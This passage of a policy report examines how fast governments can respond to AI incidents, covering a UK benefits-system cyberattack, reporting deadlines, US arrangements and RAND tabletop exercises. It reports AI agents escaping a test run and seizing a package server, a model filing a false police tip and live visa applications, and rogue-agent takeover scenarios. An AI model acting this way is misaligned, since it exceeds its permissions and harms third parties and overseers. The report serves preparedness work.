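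Some of the affected systems held personal data, but both Burnham and the department said there was no evidence so far of anyone taking it. That could change, because investigators can take a long time to establish what an intruder copied. If no data was taken, the shutdown may have stopped the intruders in time, or it may have been unnecessary because they were never close to the data.

The Legal Aid Agency, which pays for legal help for people who cannot afford it, shows how long this can take. It learned of an attack on its online services on 23 April 2025, and a minister told the Commons on 19 May (Sackman, 2025, *Legal Aid Agency*). In October 2026, 539 days after the discovery, the government was still correcting its account. It had said that the stolen records dated from 2007 onwards, but *Legal Aid Agency Cyber-Security Incident* (Sackman, 2026) reported that a small proportion were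 older and that one went back to 1978.

The dates of the stolen records run up to 16 May 2025, 23 days after the agency became aware of the attack, so the criminals could probably still copy data during that time. This is the best evidence for the DWP's decision, although it is a single case involving different systems. Avoiding a repeat seems worth a few days of inconvenience for claimants.

### How much AI was involved

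Burnham's statement to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, became firmer as he spoke. He first said that the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools". Later in the same answer, Martin reports, he said the government was "confirming" it. His office used weaker wording that day, writing that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools. The work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, told the Commons that the government believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI.

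The government has not said what the attack involved, which agency made the assessment, or whether AI helped human hackers or an agent carried out the attack itself. It has not named a suspect, and on 2 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was unknown whether another state was behind the attack. The government may have good reasons not to say more, since the investigation was still under way and a detailed description could help the attackers hide better next time.

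Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because the Slammer worm of 2003 used no AI and still spread faster than people could respond. The "nature" of the activity could be stronger evidence, for instance if the intruders changed their methods within seconds each time a defence blocked them, but no official has said what that nature was.

It is at least plausible that the attackers used AI, given how common AI-assisted attacks have become. In a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham says that the NCSC received more reports of such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. *British government takes services offline following 'cyber incident'* (Martin, 2026) notes that the NCSC had publicised a marked rise in these attacks a few days before the DWP was hit, so some of the increase in reports may come from people looking harder. The NCSC also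 stressed that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness.

The difference between an AI assistant and an AI agent hardly mattered on the first night, because disconnecting a website stops either from using it. The difference matters more afterwards. If the attackers had rented a commercial model, its developer might hold records of what they did and could close their account, but no developer would have records or an account to close if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

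Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, two days after the attack was detected. His office says he asked about their research and the pace of progress, but its account does not mention the attack. It is not publicly known whether anyone asked the companies' security teams to search their records, so there is no way to tell whether a standing channel would have helped.

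### The plans of 12 October

The government announced its work on AI-agent incidents 45 days before the attack. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister said that when agents cause a serious incident, the government must be able to find out quickly what went wrong, contain the risks and support the people affected. In this report's terms, those tasks are assessment, containment and consequence management.

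The government's commitments are less specific than its aims. Near the start of the statement, Narayan says the government will "establish a specialist capability" for major incidents involving agents. In the more detailed passage later, he says only that it is taking "the first steps" and developing plans, which it will build on over the following weeks and months. The Cabinet Office was equally cautious in its press release that day, saying officials would look at how to respond and that this would require new expertise. Neither document gives a date for finishing the plans.

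"Serious harm" also has no defined threshold, so the plans have no trigger. Narayan names three bodies working on the plans but does not say which would lead in an emergency, who would be on call at night, how a company should report an incident, or who could order a system to stop. The scope is unclear too. The statement refers at one point to agents that act beyond their instructions, and at another to any case in which agents cause serious harm. A criminal's agent that did exactly as it was told would fit only the second description, and the attack on the DWP could have been such a case.

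The DWP could act quickly because it controlled its own systems and had practised disconnecting them. In an incident involving AI agents, the systems to disconnect may belong to a company, possibly a foreign one, whose staff may never have rehearsed with British officials. Even a government team with excellent technical knowledge would lose hours if it first had to find out whom to ring and what it was allowed to ask, so the plans will probably need to settle both in advance.

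The most concrete part of the October announcement was about prevention. In two pilot programmes, officials used AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code belonging to 18 departments, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of this work. He did not say whether the DWP was one of the 18. Fixing flaws before an attack saves more time than convening officials faster, but it would not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

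### The Taskforce, the Cabinet committee and the action plan

Two newer bodies sit above this work. Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, chairs the AI Taskforce, which reports directly to the prime minister and leads the government's wider effort to benefit from AI while limiting its risks. On 30 November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The same day, he published a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

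| Body | What the government has said | What it has not said |
|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Security Centre | helps to write the AI-agent plans | whether it would lead the technical response |
| AI Security Institute | tests advanced models and helps to write the plans | whether its staff would be on call |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | helps to write the plans | whether it would be the lead department |
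| AI Taskforce | leads wider work on AI and reports to the prime minister | whether it has any role in an emergency |
| AI Cabinet committee | oversees AI's opportunities and safety, with the prime minister in the chair | who its members are, and how it would work with COBR |

Neither the Taskforce nor the committee appears to be meant for emergencies. The committee could still help in one, because ministers who discuss AI regularly would need less explanation when something went wrong. It could also settle in advance who may order what. But with so many bodies involved, officials could spend the first hour of an incident working out which body is in charge. During WannaCry, the NHS spent more than five hours doing this.

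The National Cyber Action Plan, which is meant to protect businesses and the public from criminals and hostile states, could close some of these gaps. The government has repeatedly delayed it. It had still not appeared in early December 2026, though Burnham's office had promised it for 9 December. A separate plan, the *Government Cyber Action Plan*, which Murray (2026) presented to Parliament in January, covers the public sector's own systems. Ministers admitted then that they could not meet their target of protecting every government organisation from known weaknesses by 2030.

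Narayan said in October that the new plan would call on all organisations to take responsibility for their own security. He did not say that it would contain the procedures for AI-agent incidents. The prime minister's office listed £500 million of new money from the Budget for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It did not mention any money for a team to respond when an agent causes harm.

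## Reporting deadlines and standing lines between AI companies and governments

Britain's plans of October 2026 do not set out how an AI company should report an incident. California, New York and the European Union already have reporting rules in law for the largest developers, with deadlines between 24 hours and 15 days. The Future Society, a think tank that works on AI emergencies, cautions that "reporting is not response", because the United States has no federal plan for a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The deadlines also do not make detection faster, because each one starts when an organisation discovers an incident, however long ago it began.

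### Five sets of deadlines

| Rule | Who reports | Time limit | Starts when the organisation | Recipient | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | developers of the largest AI models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour limit a suitable authority such as the police | in force since January 2026 |
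| RAISE Act, New York | large AI developers | 72 hours | determines that an incident occurred | a new office in the Department of Financial Services | enacted, applies from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | learns of its model's role | the EU's AI Office | in force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
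| CIRCIA, United States | operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | reasonably believes an incident occurred | CISA | final rule under White House review in November 2026 |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, Britain | essential services, data centres and IT service providers | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 hours for a full report | becomes aware of the incident | the sector's regulator and the NCSC | in the House of Lords in October 2026 |

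SB 53 applies to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the break-ins of 2026, and OpenAI found little evidence that its agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, so California probably did not require a report on most of them. New York's act largely follows the same definitions, so its shorter deadline would not require reports on many more incidents.

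The EU's AI Act says only that providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". Specific deadlines come from a code of practice that companies sign voluntarily. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so only the act's vaguer wording applies to it. An attack like the one on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, though lawyers could argue whether the duty extends to a model still in testing.

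The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022 but still has no final rule. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that CISA missed a legal deadline of October 2025 and sent the rule to the White House a year later. Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though others can do so voluntarily.

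The British bill would not cover an AI developer just for making a model. Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against loss-of-control risks, for instance by having organisations identify and report near misses. He promised to consult the operators who would have to do this, but gave no deadline for the reports.

Of the bodies that receive these reports, only the AI Office can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and it must follow a formal procedure first. California's emergency office can coordinate the state's response to a disaster, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop an AI system. CISA can order federal agencies to disconnect a product but can only advise everyone else.

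### What a deadline would have changed in July 2026

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and it told the public a day later. A 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July, the EU's five-day limit on 25 July and California's 15-day limit on 4 August. Even if all three had applied, OpenAI could have met them without telling any government before it told the public.

A short reporting deadline might have helped in Anthropic's case. The company had identified three incidents by 24 July and published its account on 30 July. Under a 72-hour deadline, its report would have been due on 27 July, in the middle of the AI Security Institute's own incident with the same model. Under a 24-hour deadline, it would have been due on 25 July, the day that incident began. A report that day could have reached the institute just in time, but only if the American agency that received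 it had passed it to London within hours.

A reporting deadline can shorten only the time between detection and notification, which was a small part of the delay in the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model submitted the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard in early October. Detection took about two months, and notification took at most two weeks. In other tests in May and August, an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. Anthropic itself reported this to the government in October.

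Even a 24-hour reporting deadline is too long for a fast incident. Hutchins registered WannaCry's web address about eight hours after the first infected machines looked it up, and CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes. A company could have met every deadline in the table and still reported either event too late for anyone to contain it.

Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that governments should first identify which decisions a report is meant to inform, then set the deadline and the questions to suit. By that reasoning, one form cannot serve every purpose. Other companies can act on a warning with two or three facts if it reaches them within the hour. Investigators looking for the cause need logs and a careful reconstruction, which may be worth waiting 15 days for. Healey also describes a confusing present system. By its own count, the US government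 uses 13 forms and 10 websites for cyber incidents, and only three of the 22 agencies that require reports accept another agency's form. India requires a report within six hours, and a multinational company may have to report to both governments while its engineers are still fighting the intruder.

### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

The US government set up several new arrangements for AI in the autumn of 2026. None of the published ones includes an emergency line.

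Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the AI framework the administration had in September contained no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, the kind of model behind the Hugging Face attack. The White House planned to keep the text secret, so the companies involved were working largely from memory. That would be a problem in an emergency, when the engineer on duty needs a document to consult.

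On 29 September Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Reuters reported on 3 December that the signatories had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Those teams could notice problems sooner, which would help with the longest delays of the summer, but the accord provides no government contact for them to call.

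The Super Intelligence Force followed on 4 October. Jay Clayton chairs it, and its members include the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. It has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its members have considerable powers in their own departments, but the Force itself cannot fine companies or give them orders.

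After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force said that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". This demand is stricter than any limit in the table, but there is no legal penalty for ignoring it. The Force has also not published a definition of an incident or said when the obligation begins, so a company could take a week to work out what its agents did and still say that it reported immediately.

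The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. It gave Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, the job of building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and other problems. On 3 December, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) said the Force was reportedly still reviewing how incidents are reported and how Washington responds to them.

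NIST, NSA and CISA published the most detailed document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a day after the meeting. It contains ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

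These definitions are much broader than California's. The message board that OpenAI's agents were using in June would probably count as a control incident and certainly as a near miss. A report on 27 June would have come 11 days before the July escape, but OpenAI's on-call staff thought the run could safely continue, so they probably would not have filed one. The agencies suggest that companies agree on warning signs and severity scores in advance, which could leave less to the judgement of tired staff. The agencies left a common severity scale for future work.

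The definition excludes agents that follow an attacker's instructions. If criminals directed an AI agent against the DWP, that was an ordinary cyber incident with an unusual tool, and different reporting rules would apply. The person taking the first call may not know which kind of incident it is. On CISA's new voluntary reporting form, released on 9 November, the person reporting indicates whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. An agent that fills in a real visa form by mistake doesn't fit any of these categories very well.

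### Who answers the telephone

CISA has long run a round-the-clock operations centre and prints its telephone number in public warnings, so an AI company could call it at any hour. But the centre handles cyber incidents in general, and the person on duty may know little about AI agents or how to reach someone who does. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, reported that the agency had told its staff what senior officials need to know about major risks. This could help the operations centre more quickly alert the people who can convene a meeting.

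Cyber channels have already been used in real incidents. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) passed on repair guidance after the CrowdStrike failure, and Hutchins found WannaCry through Britain's threat-sharing platform. The best evidence that a channel can prevent harm comes from ransomware, because criminals often spend hours or days inside a network before they encrypt it. Researchers and companies tip off CISA when they see such an intrusion, and CISA rings the victim. CISA counted more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023. That count does not show how many victims acted in time, but the warnings went out between the break-in and the damage, when a report due within 72 hours would usually have come too late.

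For AI, the record so far consists mainly of exercises and plans. CISA's first AI incident exercise, in 2024, brought more than 50 experts from agencies and companies to a Microsoft office in Virginia, SecurityWeek reported. They practised for incidents that threaten an AI system or systems built on it, whereas in the summer of 2026 the threat was an AI intruding into other people's systems. By January 2025 CISA was promoting a JCDC playbook on AI, which explains how companies can share information voluntarily.

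The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre, modelled on those that banks and power companies use to warn each other. No public record shows such a centre passing on a warning in any of the 2026 incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. No published account of the summer's break-ins mentions anyone being alerted through that agreement, though private warnings may have gone unrecorded.

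NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting in May at which more than 400 participants discussed how to manage AI incidents. In November, the agency's list of areas for future work still included information sharing and who is responsible for what.

Britain's connection to AI companies comes instead through the AI Security Institute, which Narayan said tests powerful models before release and was then evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Its researchers therefore know people at the companies and could probably understand an engineer's description of a fault faster than a general duty officer could. But the government has not said that anyone at the institute is on call at night.

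### The value of one company's warning to the rest

AI companies use similar tools and tests, and sometimes the same outside partners, so a fault in one may well exist in others. CISA's Chris Butera put the general principle as "one organization's detection is another's protection". Events in July 2026 support it, as Anthropic found its first three incidents within three days of OpenAI's public announcement.

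That announcement came 16 days after OpenAI's staff learned that agents had taken control of the package server. If OpenAI had warned other developers on 5 July and Anthropic had reacted as fast as it later did, Anthropic might have found its misconfigured test environment by about 8 July, more than two weeks before the AI Security Institute's test went wrong.

Even a modest warning can prevent incidents at other companies. Suppose that five companies have the same fault, which gives each a 10% chance of an incident per month, and one company finds it. If the other four hear nothing for three months, each has a 27% chance of an incident (1 − 0.9^3), or about 1.1 expected incidents among them. If they hear at once and fix the fault within a week, the expected number falls to about 0.1. The warning does not help the first company, and it helps the others much less if their faults differ or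 they ignore it.

A call can also bring together people who each have part of the information needed, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July. A regularly tested list of names and numbers would have been a simple way to get the FAA onto the Pentagon's call sooner on 11 September 2001, but it would not have given anyone on the call the authority to act.

### Why a company might not call

A useful early report covers what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that the same details would help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. Lawyers may therefore want to review the report before the company sends it, which could use up the time the warning was meant to save. Companies may also hesitate for commercial reasons. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the month it disclosed the visa applications,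 and a company in that position would not want to announce an incident that turns out to be trivial.

Early reports are also often wrong. Anthropic's published account of July was too mild, even after a week's work. The Force's threat not to tolerate failures could make companies call sooner, but it could also make them wait until they are sure, or decide that a doubtful event is not an incident. Details of an unfixed flaw can also leak from a shared channel, as details of the PHP flaws did before the patches were ready, and every additional recipient adds to that risk.

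Legal protection can make companies less hesitant to report. Organisations that report voluntarily to CISA can already have some of their information shielded from disclosure. A 2015 law also limits companies' liability for sharing signs of cyber threats with the government and each other. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators wanted Congress to renew the law for ten years. Congress wrote it with outside attackers in mind, so a company whose own agent had broken into someone else's network could not be sure that it applied.

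GovAI, a research organisation, recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. Aviation safety has used a similar approach for decades, sparing pilots some penalties when they promptly report their own mistakes. But an AI company that reports a fault may also have harmed someone, and a promise not to use the report against the company could leave the victim without the best evidence. It may be enough for lawmakers to protect only the first brief warning, which others need within the hour, and let courts use the later investigation.

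## RAND's exercises with a simulated National Security Council

Some warnings from AI companies will require decisions that only the most senior officials can make. RAND, an American research organisation, has rehearsed such decisions with current and former officials. In its Robot Insurgency exercise, participants played the Cabinet members on the National Security Council's Principals Committee during a worldwide cyber-attack by AI agents that nobody controlled. The response they wanted depended on who they thought was behind the attack, and they doubted that the government could switch off the affected machines. The exercise is poor evidence of how fast a government could act, because it began with the committee already assembled.

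### The scenario and the players

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour meeting that required no preparation. A facilitator acted as the national security adviser. Players represented departments assigned by RAND but did not have to imitate real office-holders. In each of two turns, an expert briefed the players and answered their questions. The players then discussed courses of action that their imaginary staffs had drawn up, before recommending what the president should do.

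In the first turn, a cyber-attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. It had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through machines around the world and were taking over factories. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate.

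| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

People with government experience filled 17 of the 50 places, and only the fourth run had no other players. The analysts came from RAND and other research organisations. RAND looked first for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, so its players probably knew more about AI than an average group of Cabinet members.

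### Who attacked, and what to do about it

In every run, players argued about who was responsible, and each answer led to a different response. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition against terrorists, preferably including China. If the cause was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. A government that had mobilised against China in the first turn would have had trouble asking China for help a week later.

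Smith and colleagues do not report how many players blamed China or whether any group recommended military action, so the exercise does not show how often decisions made before anyone knows who is responsible are wrong. It does show one pressure towards such errors, because players who feared further attacks said they would favour a more aggressive response and disruptive preventive measures. Dick Cheney acted under the same pressure in 2001 when he ordered an attack on what turned out to be a medical helicopter.

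Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Officials could start on these before the investigation finished, as they did when they grounded planes in 2001. But isolating a data centre also cuts off its ordinary customers. Players asked for estimates of the social and economic effects of emergency measures but did not have them.

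The players learned from the script after a week who was responsible. Real investigators have taken longer. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and US agencies took 23 days after the SolarWinds disclosure to say that the intruders were probably Russian.

### Machines that belong to somebody else

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure. They did not know which systems were most at risk, or whether a shutdown on that scale was possible. They started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors because they had nothing more detailed. Companies, including some foreign ones, would have to help because they make and run the machines. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since an agent in control of a robot might not obey a command sent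 over the network. Others worried about security and civil rights.

The government would also need companies' help to assess the attack. Players wanted to examine an AI model quickly, trace its owner and work out whether the attack was deliberate or an accident. Many pointed out that most people with the necessary skills work in the private sector, and that only the owners of the affected networks could see much of what the agents were doing. The players could not settle whether the government should build its own team or arrange to borrow the companies' experts. Britain has partly built a government team of this kind in the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan.

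Communication was another weakness. In one run, players realised that agents this widespread would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks, so they could not rely on ordinary lines to reach companies or allies. A standing channel would also be vulnerable unless it ran on a separate, secure connection. All four groups wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some players saw this as civil defence, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

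In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then and put more weight on preparation, including backup systems for critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had made a similar case for emergency protocols a few months earlier in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

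The players' pessimism comes partly from the script. RAND's designers had the agents spread worldwide within a week whatever the players recommended in the first turn, so the players had no chance to contain them early.

### What the exercise left out

Most of the stages that make up decision latency took place before the game began, or not at all.

| Stage | How the exercise handled it |
|---|---|
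| Detection | complete before the game began |
| Notification | complete before the game began |
| Assessment | an expert briefed the players, and the script identified the attacker after a week |
| Convening | players came by appointment |
| Decision | players discussed the options and made recommendations to the president |
| Execution | not played |

RAND chose dates on which it was confident of getting at least ten people. A real national security adviser can't do that, and would also have to deal with the disputes between departments that slow the NSC down. The exercise therefore shows what people argue about once they have met, but not how long they would take to meet or how long they would argue. Two turns, each with a briefing, had to fit into two hours, so the timetable limited the discussion however much the players still disagreed.

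The discussion may have been easier than a real one because players had no department to answer to afterwards and nobody would die if they were wrong. The fourth group, made up entirely of officials, was probably the most realistic, but Smith and colleagues do not compare its recommendations with those of the other groups.

RAND calls its results an initial view. Its staff made small changes to the scenario between runs. The analysts who watched the games chose which issues to call "key", partly from written notes, and say their list of missing capabilities is incomplete. RAND will not judge which policies are best until it has run a scenario enough times to look for trends. The agreement among all four groups is good evidence that officials would ask for a way to shut down machines selectively, but it is not evidence that one would work.

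RAND plans to run the scenario again with improvements, such as a ready-made response plan or a way to trace the attack quickly. If it kept everything else the same, comparing the new runs with the earlier ones could show whether the improvement changed what players recommended.

### RAND's other scenarios

Robot Insurgency is part of a series of exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. By October 2025 the series included 52 runs across nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven of RAND, who says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction. RAND has since reported hundreds of simulations.

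Two of the other scenarios are relevant to how fast a government can decide. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of one in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year and an American company then claims to have built it first. Players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, which would have meant "short-circuiting" the government's normal processes. Officials who believe that time is short may therefore skip the review that could correct that belief.

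In the other scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. These players, too, joined the crisis after somebody had detected it. They ranked biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to improve.

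### Exercises by other organisations

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held a simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025 that started with less certainty than RAND's exercises. Players representing the CIA, the State Department, China and others received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference. They had to decide what to believe while events continued. The institute's report, *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), concludes that current ways of handling crises may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats, but it gives no times to support the point about speed. One attendee, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all.

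In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran a game in which members of two House committees defended the United States against an AI agent playing China. It was set in summer 2027, during a crisis over Taiwan. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. Five were physical, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI or the data it relies on. A side won a target by having three more tokens on it than its opponent.

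The agent began with West Coast ports, where the simulated disruption lasted roughly three to five days. It then moved to targets the Americans had left exposed, first the software that coordinates shipping and later the data used to forecast demand and route cargo. An attack on data matters particularly to a crisis committee because its members may meet quickly but base their decisions on false figures.

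The players had to choose which networks to defend first and how closely to work with the companies that run them, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). The organisers asked reporters to leave before play began, so the public accounts of the discussion come from CSIS and the participants. Members of Congress write the laws that determine who can make these decisions, but they would not make them themselves in a real crisis.

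Other exercises have rehearsed different parts of a response. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the agency's first two exercises on AI incidents. The first, in 2024, lasted four hours, and the second tested a draft of the agency's playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, spent a day in spring 2025 exploring possible futures with the think tank CIGI. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary and urges governments to prepare at once for the most challenging futures.

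AI companies hold exercises too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyber-attack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. The planning focused on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Briefing Congress would do little to contain a catastrophe, although engineers may be practising containment separately.

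None of these organisers appears to have published decision times.

### How to time a response

An exercise about speed would have to start with the first sign of trouble, such as an odd alert at an AI company at three in the morning on a Sunday. The staff on duty would know that exercises happen but not when. An operator would carry out the order on a test system. Observers would have to record when each of the six stages ended and whether the meeting made a decision or only asked for more information.

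Some of these alerts should be false. If every exercise ends in catastrophe, players will learn that the quickest and most drastic response is always right, and nobody will find out how often they would shut down a harmless system. During NORAD's false alarm of 1979, the correct response was to spend eight minutes checking. A useful score would therefore count wrongful shutdowns as well as how long players take to respond.

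CSIS recommends varying the warning time and how far companies cooperate. The same method could test a standing channel, by giving it to a random half of the teams and comparing their notification times with the other half's. A pre-delegated decision could be tested the same way.

Four runs would be too few to measure how much time a faster procedure saves. If teams' decision times had a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the average of four runs would have a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 48 minutes, which could hide most of the benefit. With 52 comparable runs, the margin would fall to about eight minutes. Short drills are easier to repeat that often than full meetings of Cabinet members, and they could cover detection, notification and convening, where most of the delay occurred in several real cases.

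*Train as you fight* (2026), a CyberScoop commentary by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky, argues that checklists and plans are not enough, and that government agencies need realistic exercises to find their blind spots before an attack exposes them. But a surprise drill takes duty staff away from real alerts, and one that is too convincing could set off a real response. Governments may have timed their own drills and kept the results secret, because publishing them would reveal to attackers how long they had.

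## Which decisions could be delegated in advance

Many plans for AI emergencies call for triggers, but few say exactly what each trigger should set off or who would be responsible. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should start an emergency response. They asked AI companies to write escalation procedures, practise them and prepare fast, flexible containment. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

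### What others have proposed

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) makes ten recommendations to the US government, including response plans with "red lines" or "triggers", regular drills, and an emergency unit that would alert national security advisers. In the paper's loss-of-control scenario, a developer doubts its own safeguards but keeps using its model because it fears that a less cautious rival will overtake it. A company in that position could always find a reason to wait, so it makes sense to set the trigger before a company faces that pressure.

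CNAS also wants contingency plans, and it would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's centre for testing AI, in charge of coordinating federal work on AI risks. Officials would then know whom to call, but the government would still have to decide what orders the centre could give.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to proposing that governments delegate decisions in advance. It calls for emergency powers that switch on automatically under pre-defined conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions and open international channels, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. But somebody would still have to decide how to use those powers, including which system to restrict.

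Gruetzemacher matches responses to three classes of severity. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre. Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, for instance by shutting down a cloud region or part of a network. Class 2 measures are wide-scale emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure, including power. The paper takes separate approaches to accidents and hostile systems, which are hard to apply at the first alarm because responders may not yet know which they are facing. A short halt to one system is a reasonable start in either case.

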